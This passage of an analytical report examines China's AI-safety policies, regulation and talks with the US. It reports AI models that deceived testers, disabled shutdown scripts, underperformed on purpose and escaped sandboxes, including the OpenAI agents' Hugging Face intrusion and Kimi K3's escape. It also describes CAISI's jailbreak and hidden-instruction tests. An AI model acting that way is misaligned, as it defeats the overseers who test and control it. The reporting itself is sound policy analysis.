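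China clearly gains standing from WAICO, which gives it a headquarters, a membership it helped to recruit and a platform from which to criticise Washington. Reports of the founding agreement describe aims and principles but mention no duty to test models, report accidents or accept inspection. Membership therefore seems to demand little of those who join, and China would give up little by joining whether or not its leaders feared losing control of AI. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing and argued that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" cannot govern the technology, and many governments that don't trust Beijing would agree with him.

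### Open-weight models and the refusal to slow down

China's enthusiasm for open-weight models is harder to reconcile with its safety language. According to the Trivium China Podcast, about 70 percent of the modified models on Hugging Face now derive from Chinese ones. Kendra Schaefer, a guest on the podcast, describes openness as a geopolitical position for Beijing. A government seriously worried about terrorists or runaway systems would presumably hesitate over models that nobody can withdraw after release. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation which found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, refused requests for help with biological weapons less reliably than American models did.

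Chinese leaders may judge that today's open models are not dangerous enough to justify giving up the influence those models bring. Schaefer thinks a major security incident could change that judgement. The Brookings proposal would keep open-source policy and chip controls out of the official talks so that negotiators can make progress on narrower subjects. That may be a sensible way to protect the talks, but it would leave the Chinese policy that most needs explaining off the agenda.

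China's refusal to slow down can be explained without assuming deceit. Kyle Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, writes that Chinese companies are also working on AI that improves itself, but think takeoff is a long way off because they have less computing power and are progressing more slowly. Chinese policymakers seem to agree, so a slowdown would mean accepting second place to avert a crisis they don't expect soon. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, adds in War on the Rocks' *Triumph or Procrastination?* that Beijing suspects American safety talk is meant to get China to accept second place. Trump also refused to slow down, so the refusal is little evidence that Beijing in particular is insincere.

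### Whose control?

Beijing may also be sincere about AI safety but mean something different by it than Americans assume. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security. Channing Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, argues that the party's immediate concern is whether AI will weaken its command of information and social order. She also asks whose control Xi means when he calls for human control of AI.

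Lee's best evidence is an essay that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published in September. Chen listed six kinds of AI risk, starting with political ones, such as a convincing fake video of a senior leader that spreads quickly and causes unrest. His remedies were stronger party leadership, tighter management of data and more domestic technology. He did not suggest slowing development. China's cabinet wants the use of AI agents and smart devices to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Lee finds some Chinese officials and researchers who study loss of control, but she thinks they have much less power than the security and industrial ministries.

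Beijing's fear of unrest is sincere and has nothing to do with winning concessions from Washington. It would still disappoint American negotiators, because a government can be very strict about fake videos and do nothing about a model that escapes its test environment. But Chan sees some overlap between the two governments' concerns, since Beijing has begun to pay more attention to cyberattacks, which also worry Washington.

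### Liu Chong and the case for sincerity

Some Chinese experts have asked for cooperation in language that American safety researchers would recognise. One is Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a large think tank in Beijing. In an article on the two countries' AI relations, he called for shared terms for the risks and a minimum framework for managing them that would last despite the rivalry.

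Both requests address real problems. Officials who use the same word for a rogue model and a subversive video need to agree on definitions before they can warn each other about either. Durability matters because Beijing has suspended talks before. Kimmel recalls that it suspended military, law enforcement and climate dialogues after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. A framework that survived rivalry would oblige both governments to keep talking about AI, but it would not necessarily restrain either country's laboratories.

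CICIR is affiliated with the Ministry of State Security, which runs China's foreign espionage and protects the party's rule at home. Liu Chong's article is therefore weaker evidence of what independent Chinese scholars think than a university professor's might be, though it may be better evidence of which ideas the security services are willing to let circulate. A sceptic could reasonably suspect that it was meant to reassure foreigners. It does not commit the government to anything, and where it differs from Chen's essay, the priorities Chen sets out as minister are the better guide to the ministry.

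Other Chinese statements are harder to dismiss as diplomacy. *Superintelligence development* (2026), published by China Daily in February, is a People's Daily commentator's interview with Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Its headline included the phrase "better slow than sorry". Zeng said that countries with advanced AI, which include China, have a greater duty to prevent the reckless development of superintelligence. China Daily noted that his views were not necessarily its own, and seven months later it attacked Amodei for proposing to slow down.

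*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, collects similar statements, including a warning from Andrew Yao that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". MIRI wants an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, so it has reason to look for encouraging signs. But the quotations are public, and some show that Chinese scientists were making these arguments several years ago, before there was a dialogue with Trump to bargain over.

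Visitors to China have also come back encouraged. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren went in the spring to discuss loss of control, and they report in *Ahead of Beijing* (2026) that they found a basis for structured talks about it. However, people who agree to such meetings are probably more worried than the average official. Nine days before Amodei's essay, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argued for practical cooperation alongside competition in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). She later accused Amodei of protecting his company's interests, but she evidently thought it was possible to distrust an American company and still want to work with Americans.

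### Four costly signals

A government can have both strategic and sincere reasons for saying the same thing. Even Chinese leaders who feared AI-assisted biological weapons would prefer rules drafted in Shanghai to rules drafted in Washington, and would ask for chips if they thought they might get them. McGuire also has mixed motives, since he wants both to prevent catastrophe and to widen the American lead. The strategic and sincere readings of Beijing's language predict different behaviour only where safety would require China to give something up.

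Researchers therefore look for costly signals, acts that a government would be unlikely to take unless it meant what it says, because they cost it something. A speech about human control is cheap for a sincere leader and for a cynical one. Four kinds of action would be more expensive:

- legally binding safety duties on Chinese AI companies
- enforcement of those duties against an important company
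- delays to the release of models that fail safety tests
- disclosure of China's own AI incidents

Binding rules are evidence that Beijing is sincerely concerned about AI safety only if they cover the dangers in dispute. The September safety framework is only guidance, and China's binding rules apply mainly to services offered to the public, as Poe Zhao explained to The Indian Express. A law requiring every developer of a frontier model to test whether the model deceives evaluators, even when only the developer's own staff use it, would be evidence of that concern. Another rule against politically sensitive answers would not, because the party wants that rule anyway.

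Enforcement is ambiguous evidence too, because Chinese regulators can punish a company for many reasons. A fine on DeepSeek or Alibaba would be evidence of real concern about safety only if the stated offence were something like skipping a test for dangerous capabilities.

Delaying a release over safety would be especially strong evidence of sincere concern if the model were open-weight, since a rival could take its users in the meantime. But delays can have other causes, and a company short of chips might use safety as an excuse. An outsider would want to know which test the model had failed and what the developer changed before releasing it.

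Disclosure is probably the hardest for Beijing. Schaefer expects that China would withhold what had happened after a serious incident, as she thinks it did with Covid-19, and Bresnick doubts the new incident channel for much the same reason. Paul Triolo also points out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments first need domestic systems that require companies to report serious incidents to them. Chinese companies publish little voluntarily. Only five of ten leading developers reported any safety test results with a release over the past year, according to Concordia AI figures cited in The Korea Times.

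A lack of disclosures would not show that Beijing was indifferent, though, because a secretive government might fix a dangerous model without telling anyone. A prompt and embarrassing admission would be strong evidence that it was serious about safety. But even strict rules at home would show only that Chinese leaders fear the technology, and those leaders might still refuse to accept limits alongside the United States.

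## What China does about AI risk at home

Chinese regulators kept working on AI risk while the press attacked Anthropic. On 14 September 2026, the day after the Global Times editorial, a standards committee called TC260 published the third edition of its AI safety framework. The committee works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main regulator of the internet and AI. The new edition contains the committee's most explicit warnings so far about losing control of AI, but it is guidance that companies are not legally required to follow.

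Chinese officials often mention frontier AI risks in speeches and guidance, but the rules that companies must obey deal mainly with political content, personal data and user protection. No Chinese regulator is publicly known to have punished a developer for failing to test a model for dangerous capabilities.

### Official language before and after the attacks

Chinese officials warned about losing control of AI years before Amodei's essay appeared. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", a remark that MIRI includes in its collection of Chinese statements.

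A more authoritative statement came in April 2025, when the Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so top leaders, held a study session on AI. Ministries take their priorities from these sessions. Xi said that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. He asked for laws, policies, application norms and ethical rules, along with systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, to keep AI "safe, reliable and controllable". He also said that China must become self-reliant in advanced chips and basic software, so he was not calling for AI development to slow down.

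In Shanghai in July 2026, Xi repeated much of that list and added that China must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", as MIRI quotes him. Two months later, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) repeated the passage on monitoring, early warning and emergency response almost word for word.

The Reuters report *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, published in The Straits Times, traces the wording through the first two frameworks. A longer version in The Standard includes a warning that Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, gave twelve days before the Global Times editorial.

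| Date | Speaker or text | Position on loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Framework 1.0 | Nobody can rule out that a future AI will gather resources, copy itself and compete with people for control |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | A sudden leap in intelligence could come first; preventing loss of control becomes a governing principle |
| July 2026 | Xi Jinping | AI should "always remain under human control" |
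| 1 September 2026 | Wang Lihong | Officials should watch for frontier models that bypass sandboxes and attack real systems |
| 14 September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | Models have already deceived testers, resisted shutdown and broken out of test environments |
| 15 September 2026 | Foreign Ministry spokesman | Safeguards must improve promptly to stop AI "getting out of control" |

The first framework treated loss of control as speculation about the future, but the third includes a list of incidents. A boxed passage based on industry reports describes models that altered or disabled a script meant to shut them down, models that deliberately performed worse once they noticed a test, and models that broke out of isolation into real outside systems to raise their test scores. The last case closely resembles what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. The passage names no company, although naming an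 American one would have suited the newspapers' campaign.

The preface is even closer to Amodei's view. It states that AI is already showing signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and that people should be vigilant about whether it will outrun human foresight and control. This was Amodei's first reason for wanting to slow down, but TC260 calls innovation the "first priority" and proposes to manage the risks as development continues.

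The release date proves little, because TC260 publishes its framework every September during a national cybersecurity week. It must have done most of the drafting before Amodei's essay appeared. But the passage about intrusions suggests that TC260 was still revising the text after the July attack, and the CAC could have toned the framework down or postponed it if it had wanted to match the press.

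Officials used similar language after the editorials. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun complained of "fearmongering" on 14 September. The next day he called for stronger safeguards and cited the new framework, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). His call for laws, policies, application norms and ethical rules came almost directly from the Politburo session.

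Chen Yixin, the state security minister, published an essay on AI risk on 13 September. According to etnet's *國家安全部部長撰文談AI發展六大風險挑戰* (2026), he named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs that AI was making cyberattacks much cheaper and easier, with serious risks for China's critical infrastructure. He also called for a platform to supervise AI safety. Whatever Global Times thought of Anthropic's motives, the minister evidently believed the danger was real.

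The news agency Xinhua was similarly restrained in *前沿模型能力加速跃升 AI治理迎来新考验* (2026), a round-up of September's AI news. It reported that another Anthropic model had entered an outside computer system without permission during a test. It described the company's remedies, including stricter isolation and monitoring that can intervene in real time, and made no accusation about the company's motives. DoNews' *AI智能体标准立项，安全治理从模型走向接口协议* (2026) reported that by mid-October the industry ministry had asked for comments on planned standards covering AI safety governance and the connections between agents and other software.

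The third framework does contain a complaint about Washington. It lists, among AI's inherent risks, countries that use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을...* (2026) calls this the most notable clause. The same complaint appeared in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), so it did not originate as a reply to Amodei or to the latest controls. The official language on export controls has changed little since then, while the language on loss of control has become more concrete.

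The Chinese term *shikong*, "loss of control", covers more than its English counterpart usually does in AI safety. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition of it in Chinese writing on AI. The glossary's description covers both a machine that departs from its rules or its users' wishes and people who can no longer manage the machine. An AI office assistant that deletes the wrong files would fit the first part of that description. Officials who warn of *shikong* in AI agents may therefore mean ordinary malfunctions, though deceiving testers or disabling a shutdown script is hard to interpret that way.

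### What the guidance asks of companies

Universities, government institutes and companies including Alibaba and Huawei contributed to the framework's second edition, according to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025). Sheehan and Singer compare it to the voluntary risk framework of America's standards agency, but expect Beijing to turn its version into binding standards much faster. Four months after the first edition, TC260 had drafted a plan of the standards needed to implement it. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect.

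Framework 2.0 recommends that developers build human control into the critical stages of an AI system so that people keep the final decision, and that they include "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. It also advises them to leave sensitive nuclear, biological, chemical and missile material out of their training data to keep weapons knowledge from terrorists. Companies could follow this advice today, but verifying that they had would be harder. An inspector can confirm that a stop button exists, but it is much harder to confirm that a model capable of deceiving its testers will shut down when the button is pressed.

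Some Chinese specialists saw the second edition as a real change. Sheehan and Singer report that Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that it had brought existential risks into policy. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called its emphasis on human control a "major leap" and said the framework was meant to protect humanity's long-term survival, according to China Daily (2025). Wang's commentary appeared on the CAC's website, which suggests that the regulator does not dismiss extinction risk as an American fantasy.

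Open-weight models are an awkward subject for Beijing because it promotes them abroad. The second framework warned that criminals could use them to train "malicious models", which Sheehan and Singer describe as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the dangers of open weights. Its only remedy was to assess inherited security flaws more carefully. The third edition concedes that users can remove an open model's safety mechanisms and that nobody can repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders cannot easily audit them. Both criticisms are accurate, and the one about open models goes against a Chinese commercial interest.

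The third edition also has a long appendix on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. OhmyNews compares the appendix's advice to personnel management. It says operators should give each agent an identity and only the permissions it needs, and have a human approve risky operations. When an agent is retired, the operator should cancel its credentials and close any processes still running. These precautions would help against an office agent with too much access, and would have some value against a more capable one looking for ways to escape.

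Companies do most of the work under the framework. They should consider safety at every stage from a product's design to its withdrawal, while government departments write rules and standards and monitor the results, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). An official at a government cyberspace institute described a three-layer testing system in which a company assesses itself, a third party checks the assessment and regulators inspect a sample.

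Much of that system does not exist yet. Three days after the release, Wang Zhiwei, an official at a CAC technical centre, acknowledged to the broadcaster that China still lacked regular professional testing for contaminated training data, for backdoors in open-source components and for the strength of models' safety guardrails. Beijing therefore currently has limited means of finding out whether developers follow the advice.

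Chinese companies and regulators also have many AI risks to consider besides loss of control. The second framework covers nearly thirty risks, and the third framework includes illegal content that threatens China's ideology, "cognitive warfare", feeds that show people only what they already like, and AI's carbon emissions. No company or regulator can treat all of these as urgent. Sheehan and Singer observe that political content has been the main concern behind China's binding AI rules, and they expect that to continue.

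They also conclude that the second framework was written mainly for readers in China. The CAC launched it at a domestic event instead of waiting a week for the UN General Assembly, and the first edition had already led to domestic standards. TC260 publishes official English translations, and foreign approval is surely welcome. But a text that Chinese engineers are supposed to use is better evidence of concern about AI risk than one written only for diplomats.

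### Binding rules

Chinese AI law dealt with content first. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to keep its output in line with "core socialist values". According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*, an April 2025 national standard on the security of these services lists 31 risks in five categories, the first of which is violating those values. A chatbot developer therefore has a strong legal reason to test its model's answers about politics and a much weaker one to test whether the model could help someone design a pathogen.

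A clause on AI in the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to supporting AI research and infrastructure, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and supervision. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* finds no new legal requirements in the clause. It may give later regulations a firmer basis, but on its own it does not require developers to run tests or report accidents.

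The rules on human-like AI services are much stricter. They took effect on 15 July 2026 and apply to companies whose chatbots imitate people and provide companionship. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* indicates that these companies can no longer offer minors an AI partner. Shortly before the deadline, the South China Morning Post's *ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom* (2026) reported that the two companies would disable custom human-like agents. Beijing can make its largest technology companies withdraw products. It did so here to protect children and social order, which is a different problem from preventing a model from escaping its test environment.

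### Rules for agents

Binding rules could come to cover loss of control through the regulation of AI agents. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, the popularity of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, made agent safety a national concern in China, and cybersecurity authorities, senior officials and state media responded. TC260 had already made agents one of its six priorities for AI safety standards in 2026.

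On 8 May the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued joint guidelines on AI agents. Under these, developers should get better at detecting, interrupting and blocking improper behaviour by an agent, and at recovering from it. Users should know what an agent decides on its own and keep the final say. The guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a risk. Reuters calls these provisions requirements, but *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理* (2026), an article by lawyers on Mondaq, describes the text as a policy document. The guidelines are not a law with penalties, though a developer that disregarded them would risk trouble with its regulator.

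In June the market regulator published seven national standards for how AI agents identify themselves, find each other and use tools. It plans to make the standards on identity codes mandatory at a suitable time, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】智能體互聯國家標準發布，小米、快手等企業參與編制* (2026). The codes would help investigators work out whose agent caused damage, but would not prevent the damage. An agent that had stolen another's credentials might also carry the wrong code.

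The most important project began in July, when the Standardization Administration approved work on a mandatory national standard, *Basic Requirements for the Security of Agent Applications*. Companies in China may not sell products or services that fail a mandatory standard. The CAC oversees the project, and China Mobile, a state telecoms company, leads the drafting with an electronics standards institute and the national cybersecurity emergency centre. Yi Xin (2026), in *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项*, lists the risks the standard will address, including agents that leak information, exceed their permissions, misuse tools or drift from what their users intended. Yi adds that the standard will help China gain influence over international rules, a motive consistent with the bargaining view.

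Approval only starts the drafting, so companies do not yet have to comply. The planned standard would also cover only agents that companies offer to the public, while the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in OpenAI's internal testing. It would apparently not apply if a Chinese laboratory ran a similar test with its own model, even though developers are likely to first encounter dangerous new capabilities during internal testing.

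Other work leans towards everyday security. A TC260 report on agents proposes eight new standards and concentrates on data leaks, unauthorised tool use and failures that spread between systems, although it also recommends limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) reports draft requirements for how agents interact with each other and with outside tools. Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026) reports that the authorities are also building a benchmark for large models, but that the stated concerns are data leaks and hallucinations (answers that a model makes up).

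A Chinese standards body has published guidelines on responding to AI emergencies. According to Concordia AI, they set out procedures and institutional roles but mention frontier risks only briefly. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) offers one possible basis for a fuller plan. It defines a catastrophe partly as at least billions of dollars in damage, and notes that this is consistent with both the highest tier of China's natural disaster plan and a Californian AI law. Officials could adopt a similar threshold for AI accidents without first agreeing on whether extinction is plausible.

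Visitors to Chinese laboratories and regulators tend to notice these priorities more than the language of the frameworks. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of July's World AI Conference in Shanghai, concludes that the authorities are still mostly concerned with information security and politically sensitive content. It predicts that proposals about loss of control will make little progress with them and that cooperation against criminals who misuse AI has better prospects. That conclusion fits the binding rules well, but it is less consistent with Xi's speech at the same conference and the framework that followed, so the forecast about loss of control may prove too pessimistic.

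New legislation could change how China handles AI risk. Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting in August that China was speeding up research into a broader AI law, according to The Straits Times. Beijing has considered such a law for years, and researching one commits it to very little.

### Safety institutes and laboratories

The China AI Safety and Development Association is China's closest equivalent to the British and American government institutes that test AI models. Leading Chinese institutions launched it around the Paris AI summit in February 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). It is a network of existing organisations that represents China in meetings with foreign institutes, and it does not regulate anyone. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted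 that China's new world AI organisation would replace the association as Beijing's main body for AI safety work abroad.

More of the technical work comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute. In July 2025, it and Concordia AI published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that resembles the policies of American laboratories. The framework sets "yellow lines", which are early warnings, and "red lines", which mark intolerable danger. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and limited release, and the developer should suspend development or release of a model that crosses a red line. If Chinese companies adopted the framework, it would limit what they could develop and release.

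The laboratory also tested Chinese and foreign models against the lines and reported that none had crossed a red line or the yellow line for cyberattacks. Most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the researchers could not rule out that most had also crossed the yellow lines for biological and chemical risks. These results are more than a year old. In July 2026, Concordia AI launched a new version of its own risk monitor, and its *AI Safety in China* reported that the monitor's risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

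Chinese AI companies publish much less about dangerous capabilities than the leading American companies do. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024, and some publish safety results. In its paper on the R1 model, which Nature published in September 2025, DeepSeek rated the model's safety as moderate, about level with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K2 described attempts to provoke harmful answers. Alibaba has released Qwen3Guard, a set of models that screen questions and answers for harmful content.

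All of this is useful, but it mostly concerns whether a model refuses bad requests. A dangerous-capability test measures what the model could do if it complied, for example whether it could find an unknown software flaw or guide a novice through making a toxin. For an open-weight model, capability matters more than refusal, because users can train the refusals away.

Asia Society found that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules and seldom as a research priority. Several people told its delegation that American chip controls make this worse by leaving laboratories with fewer resources for testing. This is probably partly true, since a company with few chips will use them for training first. But most tests need far less computing power than training does, so the shortage cannot explain why a laboratory with enough chips to build a frontier model would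 publish no safety tests.

State institutes do some of the safety work that the companies don't. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, published a 58-page report on AI safety in November 2025 and has tested the safety of models that write code. The newsletter also reports that experts led the discussion of frontier risks at a major internet conference that month, while the official summaries of its main sessions barely mentioned AI.

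### Tests by foreign governments

*Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), by CAISI, an AI testing centre in the U.S. Commerce Department, is the largest published comparison of Chinese and American safeguards. CAISI sent the models overtly malicious requests using a common jailbreak, wording that gets around a model's refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model at the time complied with 94 percent of the requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

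CAISI also hid malicious instructions in material that agents had to read during an ordinary task. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times more likely than the American ones to follow the instructions. In the simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

The department that ran these tests also enforces the chip controls, so it has an interest in results that make DeepSeek look bad. But the gap is too large to dismiss for that reason, and it is consistent with the later test that found Kimi K2.5 more likely than American models to help with biological weapons. The figures describe DeepSeek's safeguards in 2025, and the company has released several models since.

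The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the sandbox in which the UK's AI Security Institute was testing it. Chinese models can therefore do at least some of what Chinese newspapers had been reporting as an American failure. The incident also gives Beijing a practical reason to worry about sandbox escapes, apart from anything it might want from Washington. Wang Lihong issued her warning about such escapes at the start of September.

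### Which measures would be costly for an insincere government

The speeches, the frameworks, the AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law and the emergency guidelines are not costly signals. Framework 3.0's concession about open-weight models is slightly better evidence because foreign competitors can quote it against Chinese developers, but it does not stop anyone from publishing a model.

The rules on human-like services made large companies give up products, which shows that Beijing is serious about children and social order. The mandatory standard for agents could become the first measure bearing on loss of control to require a similar sacrifice. That depends on whether the final text requires developers to show that an agent will obey an order to stop, and on whether regulators then keep a popular product off the market if it fails. If the standard covers only data leaks and permissions,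 it will be a useful cybersecurity rule but do little to address frontier risk.

The best candidate for a safety precaution by a Chinese laboratory is Z.ai's decision to release its GLM-5.3 model in stages, which Concordia reported in early September. A staged release can have commercial causes, so the decision would be much stronger evidence of caution if Z.ai had published a test result that led it to hold the model back.

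Disclosure is the weakest area. When a Chinese model escaped from its test environment, the news came from Britain. No Chinese laboratory has published anything comparable to OpenAI's report on Hugging Face about an escape by one of its own models. Chinese models may have caused fewer incidents because they have been somewhat less capable, but China also does so little regular testing that it would find fewer of the incidents that did occur.

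## The government talks on AI, from Geneva in 2024 to Shenzhen in 2026

In September 2026 Beijing and Washington agreed to set up a direct line for warning each other of AI incidents, such as a model that escapes from its laboratory and damages computers abroad. Neither government explained in its summary how the line would work. Their officials had first met to discuss AI more than two years earlier, and responsibility for the talks has since moved from diplomats to tariff negotiators.

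### Geneva, Peru and Beijing

In Geneva in May 2024, Seth Center's American delegation met Chinese officials who were more interested in chip controls than in runaway AI. The meeting ended without an agreement, and the two governments did not hold formal talks on AI again for 28 months. In July 2026, MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, advised both governments to pair senior officials with technical experts at the next talks. They also recommended that the delegations share good technical practice on cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, and not try to negotiate anything like an arms-control treaty.

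In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was the two presidents' first commitment to each other on AI. It does not cover other military uses of AI, such as choosing targets for conventional weapons, and it gives neither government a way to check what the other has built into its command systems.

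Trump's state visit to Beijing, from 13 to 15 May 2026, restarted the official talks, though the first accounts gave little sign of it. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* that the leaders discussed technology only lightly and that neither government's readout explicitly mentioned the technological rivalry. Within days Beijing confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue on governing AI, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Both governments were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI. An agreement between Trump and Xi can therefore be real even if the first summaries omit it, which matters when judging what Bessent later said about Shenzhen.

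### New York, 20 September

Reuters first reported the planned talks in July. According to its article in ThePrint, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead for the United States, but officials had not yet settled the agenda, the place or the other participants. A later Reuters report, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026), described the talks as the first in Trump's second term devoted exclusively to AI.

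The officials discussed AI during a day of trade negotiations in New York on Sunday 20 September, when Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the U.S. trade representative, Jamieson Greer, for the eighth round of the two countries' economic and trade consultations. Xinhua's report, which China Daily ran as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Zhang, 2026), covered AI in one short sentence at the end. Four days later a Commerce Ministry spokesman, He Yadong, called the discussion the first dialogue on AI under the trade consultations. The spokesman named He Lifeng and Bessent as the two leads, according to a state television report carried by the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. He did not say whether any technical experts had taken part.

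Holding the AI talks alongside the trade talks has advantages. He Lifeng and Bessent are senior enough to speak for their leaders, and they meet regularly because they have tariffs to settle. A stand-alone AI dialogue like Geneva's is easier to abandon. But Greer and Bessent also handle trade disputes, including those over chip controls. Brookings advises keeping those controls out of the AI talks, which is harder when the same people discuss both on the same day. The arrangement also ties AI safety to the tariff truce, which expires on 10 January 2027, because the AI talks would lose their forum if the trade talks collapsed.

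Bessent pressed for an incident channel at the New York meetings, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). He got a promise of one within the week.

### Two texts from the Washington summit

Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. Before they met, Trump wrote that super intelligence, his new name for AI, would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He added that China wanted the same, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Xi sounded less content with the status quo and spoke of a shared responsibility to keep the development of AI under human control.

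The two governments issued no joint statement. Late on Friday 25 September the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and about four and a half hours later Xinhua published a Chinese list of eight outcomes. The table compares what they contain on AI and military matters. The American wording on AI comes from the fact sheet as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's list and its English version, Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026).

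| Subject | White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", which the leaders agreed to use | "Artificial intelligence", with no mention of a new name |
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next meeting | "By November 2026" | In November |
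| Incident channel | The two countries agreed to establish it | The same |
| Military crisis communication | No mention | The two militaries will sign a memorandum as soon as possible |
| Arms control | Trump pushed for talks among the United States, China and Russia | No mention |

The Hong Kong news site HK01 compared the two lists point by point and found a great deal of overlap and no obvious contradictions. The wording on the general relationship is nearly identical. In May, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) referred to a relationship based on "fairness and reciprocity". By September both governments wrote "respect, fairness and reciprocity". The drafters could evidently agree on wording when they wanted to, which makes their differences on AI more notable.

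The disagreement over the name began with Trump, who thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. He wrote after the meeting that Xi "seemed to like" the change, which China has not confirmed, according to NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks*. Without adopting Trump's term, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that China respects the American choice and that the parties could "seek consensus" as the technology develops, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026).

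The name could cause practical problems. AI researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. By that definition, there has never been an "SI incident" to report. The White House clearly means AI in general, but a Chinese official deciding whether to report an event on the new line would want that in writing. The Chinese phrase, "artificial intelligence incidents", is too broad, because it could include every crash of a self-driving taxi.

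The difference between "established" and "agreed to establish" is smaller than it seems, because both governments promised a "next" exchange and so counted the one in New York as the first. The White House probably chose "established" because it was listing accomplishments for American readers.

The two dates are different promises, although HK01 treated them as the same. "By November" allows a meeting in October, and The Korea Times took it as an apparent reference to the Trump-Xi meeting in Shenzhen. On that reading, a conversation between the presidents would be enough. The Chinese list promises a round of the AI Dialogue itself, in a particular month. Whether the governments kept their word may therefore depend on which text is used.

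The White House's omission of the military memorandum is a little puzzling, since Trump could have claimed it as a useful result. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, so the omission was probably a matter of emphasis rather than disagreement. Xinhua put the memorandum after the eight numbered outcomes, of which AI was the seventh. The omission of arms control from the Chinese list is easier to explain. HK01's summary of the fact sheet describes Trump as promoting three-way talks, and Beijing would be unlikely to count a request it had not accepted as an outcome.

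Berkowitz points out that neither government explained what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

### Bessent's speech of 10 November

Bessent gave the fullest official description of the AI Dialogue in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York, nine days before the presidents met again. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". According to The Straits Times, he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command.

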